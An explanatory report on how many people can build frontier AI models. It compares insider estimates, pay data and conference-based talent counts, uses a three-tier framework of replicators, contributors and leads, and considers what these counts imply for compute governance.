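# How many people can build frontier general AI, and how concentrated they are

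## What counts as being able to build frontier general AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some companies that train these models hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Nobody keeps a register of the people who could build such systems. Published figures range from under 150 to tens of thousands, mostly because their definitions differ. Some counts include only people who could direct a whole project, while others include anyone with a relevant publication or job title. Interpreting a figure therefore requires knowing what the work consists of and how much of it a person must master to count.

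### The work behind a frontier model

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work of developing AI into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

Few developers publish more detail than that. An exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. It covers six language models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models compete mainly with other open models, but the largest companies probably follow much the same sequence of jobs.

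Work starts with data. The K2 team gathered web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and built pipelines that generated roughly 10 trillion more tokens (word fragments). Choosing the mixture is hard, and intuition can mislead. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains and hosts open models, ranks data curation as by far the most influential part of training. It gives the example of a huge archive of scientific papers, which can make small models worse because the papers are specialised and all written in one narrow style.

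The next parts of the job are the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and operations inside the network, and pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining took most of the K2 team's compute (computing power), so the team settled the main decisions beforehand with small experiments. One was batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. The team had planned to stay close to the figure the Chinese company DeepSeek used for an earlier model. In trials on three small models, halving the batch cut the training error by 2.7% to 5.1%. The gain was much smaller on text held back from training, and one of the three models did slightly worse, but the team still chose to halve it. Much of the research work consists of decisions like this, made on thin evidence because a full-size test would take too much compute.

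Distributed-systems engineers keep the computation running across hundreds or thousands of chips, since no single chip can hold the model. They split the network and the data between machines, periodically save a checkpoint (a snapshot of the model), and restart after failures. Late in the first phase of the largest K2 run, the error suddenly rose about twentyfold. An automatic monitor restarted the run from the latest checkpoint, but the spike kept returning at almost the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps fixed it. A similar problem then appeared a little later in the run, and the system resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback got past it. The run needed 40 of these deeper rollbacks in all. The team deliberately gave the monitor no rule for these cases, so that an engineer would have to decide how far to go back.

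Post-training then makes a text predictor useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The K2 team trained five versions of its largest model this way, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged them into one model and used worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

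Teams also evaluate the model throughout this work. Hugging Face had trained its SmolLM3 model on about a trillion tokens when tests showed it doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point, although the error curve looked healthy. Because of a single line of code, the chips that shared the model's layers had all used the same random seed to set their starting values, which left parts of the network correlated with one another. The team found the bug within a day because they had already tested nearly everything else, and they restarted training from the beginning.

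The remaining skill is choosing which experiments to run, which practitioners call research taste. Spending figures give some idea of how much it matters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates are 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest, which was most of the budget at all three companies, went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is small and the error bars are wide.

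### What papers record and what they leave out

A competent outsider could learn a good deal of this by reading. Papers describe architectures and the order of the training stages. A list in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects includes the Chinese model GLM-5, whose published recipe starts with demonstrations and then uses three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on acting as an agent, and then on general behaviour. The K2 team went much further by releasing the training data, the logs, 380 checkpoints and 17 code repositories.

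The rest of the knowledge is tacit. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) defines tacit knowledge as information that only certain researchers and engineers inside AI laboratories have, and that is often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. Technical reports, in Hugging Face's words, "only show what worked". Lewis Tunstall goes further in the abstract for his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The abstract shares whole phrases with the Hugging Face guide, so the two aren't independent sources. The obvious omission is dead ends. A team that already knows which ideas fail at scale can skip testing them.

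Companies have been more secretive about post-training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on an open model trained with reinforcement learning, found that the open tools and recipes for this stage still fell well short of what the leading companies had in-house. The release of K2-Horizon's reinforcement-learning code has presumably narrowed the gap since.

Tacit knowledge also spreads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct results from public information once they know those results are possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason at length before answering, several other companies had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, about seven months after its release. So the number of people who have a particular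 piece of know-how may be a good deal larger a year after they are counted.

### Three tiers of ability

Much of the confusion over numbers goes away if one sorts people by what they could do.

The **replicator tier** holds people who could reproduce a published method if they had the compute. A team needs surprisingly few of them. Hugging Face estimates that pretraining a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, now takes only "two or three people", whereas BLOOM, an earlier open model that the company helped to organise, occupied dozens of contributors for a year. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* makes a similar comparison for post-training. The Tülu 3 recipe had more than 20 authors, but two to four focused engineers could apply it afterwards. These figures are practitioners' guesses, and they assume that chips are available, along with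 data and software made by others. They also describe repeating old work, which Interconnects estimates takes a tenth of the resources of new work.

The **contributor tier** consists of people skilled enough to do specialised work inside a frontier effort, such as designing reinforcement-learning tasks or keeping a training run going. None of them could build the model alone. The K2-Horizon credits list the core team in separate groups for data at each stage, training and infrastructure, evaluation, and running the finished model, though a fair number of people appear in several groups.

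The **lead tier** consists of people who could be trusted to direct a whole frontier training effort. They decide what goes into the final run and when to abandon an approach. Interconnects argues that companies can easily enlarge the teams that acquire data and write evaluations, but that enlarging the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data "seems impossible". The K2-Horizon credits list two people under concept, design and leadership. This tier is the hardest to count because such credits identify who led the work but not how many colleagues could have led it.

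Anthropic describes a similar progression among its own staff. Newcomers carry out tasks specified by others, more experienced people are given a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. In mid-2026 the company still listed choosing problems as an area where humans had an advantage over AI, but qualified this with "for now".

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 staff. Six hundred work in sales, law, finance, customer support and similar jobs. The other 400 are engineers and researchers, many of whom work on products built around the model. Each row below is a tier that more or less includes the next.

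| Whom one counts | In the laboratory | Across ten such laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the payroll | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Replicator tier | 300 | 3,000 |
| Contributor tier | 120 | 1,200 |
| Lead tier | 6 | 60 |

More replicators would work outside these ten laboratories, in universities, start-ups and ordinary technology firms. Suppose there are 17,000 of them, bringing the total to 20,000. In this invented world, 60, 1,200 and 20,000 are all correct answers to "how many people can build frontier AI?", though the largest is more than 300 times the smallest.

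These figures are counts of people, not teams. Sixty leads would produce nothing without people to run the machines, and 1,200 contributors who all specialised in data would produce little more.

### Size and concentration

How many people belong to a tier is one matter, and how few employers, cities or countries hold them is another. A simple measure of the latter is the top-five share:

top-five share = people in the tier at its five largest employers ÷ all people in the tier

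If ten laboratories have 120 contributors each, the five largest have 600 of the 1,200, or 50%. If instead one laboratory has 600, four have 100 each and five have 40 each, the total is still 1,200, but the five largest have 1,000 of them, or 83%. A government that wanted to reach most of the contributors would then need to contact fewer laboratories.

The measure can be high even when no single employer dominates. Five laboratories with 200 contributors each and five with 40 also give 83%. The result depends on the tier too. If the same ten laboratories employ 300 replicators each, the top five have 1,500 of the 20,000 in the wider pool, or 7.5%. Shares by employer can differ greatly from shares by place. If ten rival companies all have their offices in one city, that city's share is 100% whatever the employers' shares are. A claim that AI talent is "concentrated" can be checked only if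 it specifies the tier and whether the share is by employer or by place.

### Why anyone counts

Employers count these people because they want to hire them. Regulatory interest in them comes from compute governance, which means regulating AI by tracking and restricting the specialised chips it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the basic case. It names data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with human talent needed to combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, so a government can hardly restrict access to them. Chips are physical objects, and training a large model takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, which makes the activity detectable. Owners can refuse access to their chips, and the number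 and speed of chips are easy to measure and report. Very few firms design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that manufacture them, so a rule has to bind only a handful of companies to be effective.

On that basis, a government could keep a register of chips, require reports of large training runs, or deny hardware to a developer who broke the rules. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues themselves gave this as a reason for healthy suspicion in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper.

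The argument has held up reasonably well at the frontier. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that compute was still the biggest factor in which companies could compete there, and that clever methods probably could not make up for a tenfold shortage. But Heim and colleagues acknowledged from the start that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, which makes development harder to detect and the hardware harder to withhold. They replied that the most capable models would still come from the few who could afford the most compute, as long as additional compute kept improving models. That reply addresses who reaches a capability first, so it is less reassuring to anyone worried about a fixed level of capability that is dangerous whoever reaches it and however late.

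If capable AI could be trained on modest hardware, a register of chips would not detect it. Data and algorithms would still be easy to copy, so people with scarce skills might be the only input left to monitor, which is the rationale for proposals to monitor researchers. But monitoring researchers is an awkward substitute for monitoring chips, because a researcher can pass on her knowledge to colleagues, while a chip can only be in one data centre at a time.

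The modest-hardware case comes up most often in discussions of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the human brain's. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes those principles as a combination of large-scale learning, in regions such as the cortex, and specific reflexes that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem. If such an algorithm ran on as little compute as Byrnes estimates, the engineers who coordinate thousands of chips would matter much less, and some people whom no count of AI talent now includes, especially neuroscientists, might belong in the lead tier.

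## What insiders estimate and what employers pay

### Estimates from inside the field

The most specific estimate of the lead tier comes from David Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was head of Amazon's AGI lab in August 2025. That month, in an interview for The Verge, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath asked him how many people could plan and build a frontier model "holistically". Luan said it depended on how strict one wanted to be, but that he would trust "probably sub-150" people with "a giant dollar amount of compute". He said about 500 more would be extremely valuable to an effort that already had a critical mass of the 150, and agreed that the whole pool was probably under 1,000 people.

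His two groups match the lead and contributor tiers quite well, but the wording for the smaller group is demanding. People mostly earn that sort of trust by having done the job before, so the figure probably leaves out people who could direct a training effort but have never had the chance.

Naveen Rao, then in charge of AI at the software company Databricks, had agreed with a similar estimate in December 2024. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked whether there were fewer than 1,000 researchers who could build a new frontier model, and Rao said yes. In both interviews the journalist brought up the figure of 1,000 and the expert accepted it, so the two experts' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

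In May 2025 Reuters, citing eight sources, reported that there were "a few dozen to around a thousand" elite "individual contributors", researchers whose work could make or break a model. That definition is based on their importance to an employer and leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the sources presumably had different people in mind.

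Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave a smaller number the same summer. He told Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, that it made sense to do whatever it took to get the "50 or 70" top researchers for a team. This was the size of the team he wanted, and many more suitable people might exist.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave by far the largest estimate. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports his comments to the broadcaster CNBC in August 2025. He said employers were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. But he thought OpenAI could probably find many thousands of people able to do such work, and that there were tens or even hundreds of thousands in the world. He seems to have meant people with the potential to do it, since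 most of them had never worked at a frontier laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the development of superintelligence stopped, also puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Recruiters supplied most of the estimates from 2026. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article that draws on interviews by the business outlet 36Kr, quotes a headhunter who estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recalled that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) relays a remark from Business Insider by Matt Ward, who runs hiring at the coding-tools company Cursor. Ward said he assumes that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well, then goes to find them. His rule of thumb applies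 to one vacancy at a time, and a frontier effort has many different jobs, so it is compatible with a total of many hundreds.

The best-known older estimate covers a broader group. In October 2017, Cade Metz of the New York Times reported that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research, as Slate's *Silicon Valley Is Gobbling Up A.I. Experts* (2017) noted. Gulf News' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, a reprint of his story, credits the number to Element AI, a Montreal laboratory. Today's kind of large language model did not exist yet, so the estimate doesn't fit any of the three tiers.

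| Who made the estimate | When | Whom they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element AI | 2017 | People with the skills for serious AI research | Under 10,000 |
| Naveen Rao | December 2024 | Researchers able to build a new frontier model | Under 1,000 |
| Eight unnamed sources | May 2025 | Elite individual contributors | A few dozen to about 1,000 |
| David Luan | August 2025 | People he would trust to direct a whole effort | Under 150 |
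| David Luan | August 2025 | Further valuable contributors | About 500 |
| Sam Altman | August 2025 | People capable of finding the ideas for superintelligence | Tens or hundreds of thousands |
| A headhunter in China | 2026 | People in China able to lead large-scale pretraining | About 200 |

### What insiders can see and what they stand to gain

Insiders have seen what no dataset records, such as how colleagues make decisions under pressure and which of the forty people named on a technical report did the work. Their judgement may be the best evidence for the lead tier, where public credits are least helpful. ByteDance's list is perhaps the most useful item here because someone had to write down actual names, although a company's list of people to hire also reflects what it needs that year.

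Insiders mainly see their own circle, however. The headhunter's estimate of 200 people in China alone exceeds Luan's figure for the whole world, and both can't be right if the two men mean the same thing by "leading". The headhunter may have used a lower standard, since pretraining is only one stage of the work, or the pool may have grown between the two estimates. Luan, who has spent his career at American companies, may also have known few of the Chinese researchers. In the same interview he said DeepSeek had surprised the world, which suggests that many insiders had not been counting the people behind it.

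Part of the scarcity may come from how few positions exist. Luan explained that companies can't divide up model training like ordinary software, where one engineer can write a word processor's save feature while another handles cloud storage. In model training everyone works on the same set of parameters, so a choice made in pretraining interferes with choices made in reinforcement learning, often unpredictably. Luan expects this to limit how many people get positions at the best-funded efforts, however many learn to do good work. Zuckerberg likewise told Lessin that he wanted the smallest group that could fit the whole thing in their heads. If six companies each gave 25 people a real say, 150 people in the world would have the experience Luan asks for.

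Self-interest may also have influenced these estimates. Luan had co-founded a start-up, Adept, and had moved to Amazon with most of its technical team the year before. He defended the prices that companies pay for such people as rational "just solely because of how few of them there are". Rao had sold his last company to Databricks for $1.3 billion and was helping Databricks recruit. Headhunters benefit when employers believe that candidates are rare, as do investors in start-ups that consist mostly of a few well-known researchers. Altman had an interest in a higher estimate, because Meta was hiring his staff and losing them looks less serious if tens of thousands of others could replace them.

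None of this makes any of them wrong, but it is a reason to give extra weight to remarks that go against the speaker's interest. Luan made one such remark when he said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance made a large difference very quickly if they worked beside a few experienced colleagues. If he is right, his figure of 150 could be out of date within a few years.

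### Meta's offers

Pay seems to be stronger evidence than opinion, at least when someone actually receives it. In mid-2025 Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said in June that Meta had offered many of his staff enormous sums, including signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Zuckerberg replied that many of the reported details were inaccurate. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined various kinds of compensation. It also reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers were real and thought them cheap compared with the value Meta would get.

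Other figures from that year are lower and probably more reliable. According to Reuters' sources, top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year, and Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. Top engineers at large technology companies averaged about $542,000 in salary and shares, so the DeepMind offers were about 37 times as large. Those are the extremes, and census earnings data are a better guide for ordinary researchers. In June, Fortune (2025) reported a claim by the venture capitalist Deedy Das that Zuckerberg was personally negotiating cash offers of at least $10 million a year and that several researchers had turned him down.

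Meta did recruit a team, whose core group, TBD Lab, had about 50 members in September, according to Fortune (2025). One researcher had already gone back to OpenAI after less than a month, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several more of the prized recruits left soon after arriving. 宁 cites figures from People in AI, which tracks such moves, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

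The refusals and departures suggest that an offer partly reflects what it takes to get someone to move. A researcher who leaves OpenAI may give up valuable shares, familiar colleagues and access to chips, all of which a rival has to make up for. Reuters' sources said that when a few OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining a start-up founded by the company's former chief scientist, OpenAI offered them $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in additional equity to stay. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, said that OpenAI had not been his best financial offer when he looked for a job in 2023, but he chose it because it would commit people and compute to his work.

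The history of pay is another reason not to infer the number of qualified people from what employers offer. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that top compensation had reached $500,000 by 2017. Packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. A $20 million offer in 2025 was forty times the top figure from 2017, yet the number of people who knew how to train large neural networks surely rose over those eight years. In China, 智能涌现 reports that doctoral interns at the biggest companies can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, up from an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. That is roughly a tenfold increase, without a matching fall in the number of doctoral students.

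Employers' budgets grew. Zuckerberg argued that pay was small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars a company might spend on compute. Seventy researchers at $100 million each would cost $7 billion. By 宁's count, the four largest cloud companies planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, a hundred times as much. On that scale, a researcher who prevents one failed training run can be worth a great deal of money to a company. 宁 compares the pay to insurance, because a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival hired the person. The extra pay would disappear if the bottleneck moved to another part of the work, even though the researcher would be just as able.

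### How a small difference in skill becomes a large difference in pay

A common explanation for the pay gap is that star researchers are that much better than their peers. Altman once wrote admiringly of "10,000x" researchers, a play on the old Silicon Valley idea that the best engineers are ten times as good as the average. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) offers another explanation, the superstar effect described by the economist Sherwin Rosen. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a big market and can't be replaced by a larger amount of slightly worse work.

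Sport has both features. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, in front of a worldwide audience, and two slower sprinters could not have combined their efforts to beat him. The effect also appears in ordinary wages. Epoch AI compares earnings at the 90th percentile of an occupation with those in the middle. The ratio is 4.2 for actors, whose performances can reach millions, and 1.4 for truck drivers, who serve one client at a time.

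Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and a handful of underlying models serves all of them, so one improvement reaches everyone. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones, because compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and extra researchers don't add compute.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers achieves little, because they get the same two insights and miss the third, which only the star gets.

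The example has no prices in it, but one can add some. Suppose each insight is worth $100 million to the company, or ten cents for each of a billion users. Suppose also that very good researchers are plentiful enough for the company to hire one for $1 million a year. The most it should be willing to pay the star instead is:

highest pay worth offering = ordinary pay + (extra insights × value of each insight)

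= $1 million + (1 × $100 million) = $101 million

If several companies bid for her, her pay will rise towards that limit. She would then earn about a hundred times as much as the very good researcher while producing one and a half times as many insights.

The result depends on both conditions. If the company had a tenth as many users, each insight would be worth $10 million and the limit would fall to $11 million. The pay gap would shrink from 101-fold to 11-fold, although nobody's ability had changed. If instead very good researchers had different insights from one another, two of them would give the company four insights for $2 million, or $500,000 per insight. The star's three insights would then be worth only $1.5 million, and her pay would be in line with her output.

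Rao told a story in The Verge's interview that fits this well, though he meant it as a tribute to individual talent. A programmer from one of his earlier companies, arguably the best in the world at writing code for AI chips, had gone to OpenAI. Every answer from its models now ran through his code, and Rao imagined OpenAI realising that one man had saved it $4 billion. A saving that large depends on OpenAI's scale, and the same code would have saved very little on a university's machines.

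The arithmetic shows that a hundredfold pay gap doesn't require a hundredfold skill gap, but not how large the real skill gap is. Epoch AI concedes that it knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers. Some people may have far better judgement about experiments than anyone else.

High pay implies some scarcity at the very top. As Epoch AI notes, if stars were common, one more would add little and might earn much less. But in the example, very good researchers cost only $1 million because there are plenty of them, so we would expect a wide pay gap between stars and the next rank if the next rank were plentiful. A laboratory with no star would still get two of the three insights. It would progress more slowly and might lose a race, but it would have people who could do the work. Meta's offers are therefore equally compatible with a pool of 50 capable people and a pool of 10,000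 in which 50 are slightly better than the rest.

Employers may also pay for reputation because they have trouble recognising ability without it. Altman complained that some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names". Reuters describes a wider search by Zeki Data, a firm that uses methods borrowed from sports statistics to find undiscovered talent. Zeki found that Anthropic had been hiring people with backgrounds in theoretical physics. To the extent that employers chase the same familiar names, pay reflects the number of people with a public record of success, which is smaller than the number who could succeed.

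### Paying for secrets

Some of the money may buy tacit knowledge, such as the results of experiments that competitors haven't run. Epoch AI lists this as a separate cause of high pay, along with the management duties that many stars also have. 智能涌现 goes further and describes the whole contest for talent as a purchase of recipes. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than a hundred million, so hiring someone who already knows the result may pay for itself immediately.

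The article describes Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pretraining (training on images and other media as well as text) at Alibaba. ByteDance hired him in the second half of 2024 for a package in the tens of millions of yuan, and his work became a foundation of its successful video model, Seedance. His case doesn't show how much of that package was for what he knew and how much was for his ability. The article also says that some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews, which is some evidence that employers want the information. Apple is suing OpenAI and, according to Axios, alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective recruits.

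If secrets account for much of the premium, pay is a poor measure of how many people have the ability. Few people know the latest results because few companies can afford to produce them, and the knowledge loses value as it spreads. One could test this by comparing offers to researchers who have just left a frontier laboratory with offers to equally accomplished researchers who left a year or two earlier. A larger drop between the two would suggest that more of the premium is for secrets rather than lasting skill.

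### Hiring whole teams

Companies sometimes hire a group together. In what Heath calls a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a start-up's founders and technical staff and pays a licensing fee or something similar. The start-up continues to exist, but without most of the people who made it valuable. Amazon made an early deal of this kind with Adept in 2024, and Google later did the same with the coding start-up Windsurf. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's superintelligence effort. Founders can also assemble a team without such a deal. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025.

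There is decent evidence from other professions that this can make sense. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* reviews several studies, the best known by Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. The researchers followed leading investment analysts who changed firms and found that their performance fell compared with that of stars who stayed, even though the job was nearly the same. The performance of analysts who took their teammates with them declined much less. Groysberg also found that in American football, wide receivers, who depend on complicated plans with other players, did worse after a move, while punters, who mostly kick the ball alone, did not.

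Training a frontier model involves many interacting decisions, so it seems more like the receiver's job. If so, some of what looks like a star's ability would come from the group, and dividing the price of a team by its headcount would overstate what each member could do elsewhere. The Economist suggests that AI may be partly an exception, because a few people can have a disproportionate effect and there are fewer existing staff to upset. But it adds that stars do best when they move to a stronger firm, so hiring them to catch up is a gamble.

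Teams also lose senior people. Axios reported in August 2026 that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and that she was reportedly rejoining OpenAI. *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that Luan announced in February that he was leaving Amazon to start "something new", less than two years after arriving. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quotes him on his group's Nova Act agent reaching the top of rankings for agents. Amazon had a great deal of money and a leader who would presumably have counted himself among the 150, but Bonifield described it as still struggling to keep up in the AI race.

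## Counts drawn from research publications

Recruiters and laboratory heads base their estimates on people they have heard of. The main conferences publish every research paper they accept, so outsiders can instead count the people named on those papers, look up their careers, and repeat the exercise a few years later to see who has moved.

The best-known project of this kind is the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, launched it in 2020 and updated it in 2023. MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied the tracker's method to a more recent conference.

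### How a talent tracker works

MacroPolo's tracker uses papers accepted by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large and selective machine-learning meeting. According to the tracker's 2019 figures, quoted in the blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers, and the conference accepted 21.6% of them, or about 1,430.

Roughly 5,000 people wrote the accepted papers. Because that was a lot of careers to research, MacroPolo drew papers at random and looked up 675 of their authors. It recorded where each author earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked.

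Using the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin causes some mistakes. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, counted a Chinese-born researcher with an American first degree as American unless the location of her high school was known. It also assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. That rule helps a regulator who needs to know which companies to contact, but it doesn't show where the researchers are.

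Sampling adds uncertainty. If the 675 authors were independent draws, a share of 59% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The real margin is wider because co-authors often work in the same country, so five authors from one paper provide less information than five from separate papers. Results for small groups are much less certain. In the earlier study, 11 of the 14 Chinese researchers who had attended graduate school in the United States stayed there afterward, and the margin of error on that share was 22 percentage points.

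The last step is to define an elite. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats everyone with an accepted paper as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, in line with the acceptance rate. Damien Ma, who ran the think tank, explained in Odd Lots' *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts* that the top 2% are the authors whose papers are among the few the conference picks for an oral presentation.

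These percentages are shares of papers. If 5,000 of the 15,920 people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2019 had a paper accepted, that is 31% of them. The share is higher for people than for papers because each accepted paper counts all its co-authors, and anyone who submits several papers has several chances. Many AI researchers also submit nothing to NeurIPS in a given year, so neither figure is a share of the whole field.

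### Why the elite grows with the conference

The size of the "top 20%" depends on three numbers:

people in the top 20% = papers submitted × acceptance rate × different authors per accepted paper

For 2019 this gives 6,614 × 21.6% × 3.5, or about 5,000 people. In 2025 researchers submitted more than 21,000 papers, and the conference accepted roughly a quarter. The Economist found almost 4,000 authors on a random 600 of those papers, or about 6.6 per paper. The same calculation then gives about 35,000 people. That is too high, because many people wrote several papers and are counted more than once, but even half of 35,000 would be more than three times the 2019 figure.

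Some of this growth must be real, since far more people now learn machine learning. But the tracker has no fixed standard of skill, so its elite would have grown just as much if the additional authors had been weaker than the old ones. NeurIPS would still accept about a quarter of its submissions whether only 150 people in the world could direct a frontier training effort, as David Luan thinks, or 100,000 could. So we can't tell from the count whether Luan or Sam Altman is closer to the truth.

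The 2% cut-off produces smaller numbers only because few papers get a talk. In 2018 the conference chose 30 papers for oral presentation, and MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* counted 113 authors on them. That total happens to be close to Luan's figure for the lead tier. If the conference had chosen 60 papers, the count would have been about 226 without any change in researchers' ability.

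Oral presentations are also an unreliable guide to who matters at the frontier. According to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), the two most cited papers from NeurIPS 2022 were both posters. One described how OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions using human feedback, and the other showed that language models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. Their authors would have been outside the top 2% unless they had another paper chosen for a talk.

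The reviewers aren't choosing at random, though. Across all years of the conference, the median oral paper in the same analysis has 54 citations and the median poster has 14. The paper that introduced GPT-3 was an oral paper in 2020.

### Broader and narrower counts

Element AI, the source of the 2017 estimate of under 10,000, later tried to count AI researchers properly. In 2019 it counted 22,400 people who had written at least one paper at a top AI conference in 2018, in fields including robotics, computer vision and language processing (VentureBeat 2019). The number of these researchers was 19% higher than in 2017. As expected, the 2018 count is larger than MacroPolo's population of about 5,000 for 2019, by a factor of over four, since Element AI (2019) covered 21 conferences and MacroPolo only one.

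BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reports that about 4,000 of the 22,400 people, or 18%, had done work with a notable impact on the field. Element AI used citations to rank countries by their number of high-impact researchers, with the United States first at 1,095 and Canada fifth at 45. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a total of 4,000, so the ranking presumably used a stricter test. Citations are some measure of the work, but they take years to build up, and a paper on robot grasping can collect as many as one on training language models.

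The figure of 22,400 is easily confused with the total of 22,064 that BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* gives for the same company's report from the previous year. The two totals are close by coincidence. The earlier one came from online career profiles and covered researchers with doctorates who could work on AI, whether or not they had published at a conference.

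Element AI's methods also changed from year to year. One report used only three conferences, and the next switched to papers posted on arXiv, an open repository, because conferences have a limited number of places and so fail to capture the field's growth (Element AI, 2020). MacroPolo, by contrast, chose NeurIPS because it is hard to get into. Broad sources give larger counts than selective ones, but neither choice has much to do with the ability to build a frontier model. Element AI also sold AI products and so had an interest in the subject, although its chief executive was using these large counts to argue that talent was scarce.

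*Voices of Innovation*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tried to identify a much smaller elite and lists 217 leading AI researchers in the United States as of September 2022. Ten universities and companies accounted for 62% of them, a high concentration for publication data. But most were late in their careers or already retired, and about 74% had held university posts while publishing over the previous decade. The list is therefore more useful for identifying who shaped the field than who could be running a training effort now.

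### Who the counts include by mistake and who they miss

Publication counts overstate the size of the contributor tier in one respect, because most machine-learning research doesn't involve large models. One of the papers that NeurIPS 2025 singled out asks how well a single training run can test a model's privacy guarantees. Its three authors could have written it without training anything near the frontier. Many authors are also students, who rarely have the compute to train frontier models. According to Digital Science, a data firm cited by The Economist, students make up 47% of active AI researchers in China and about 30% in the West.

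Publication counts are too low in another respect, because people who build data pipelines or keep thousands of chips running may never write a conference paper. TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* reported that Element AI acknowledged its method could overlook private laboratories and independent researchers. *Global AI Talent Flows* raised a similar objection about China. Tsinghua and Peking universities were the only Chinese institutions on MacroPolo's 2019 list of leading institutions, and the post expressed doubt that they had more top talent than the country's large technology companies. Huawei made the top 25 three years later.

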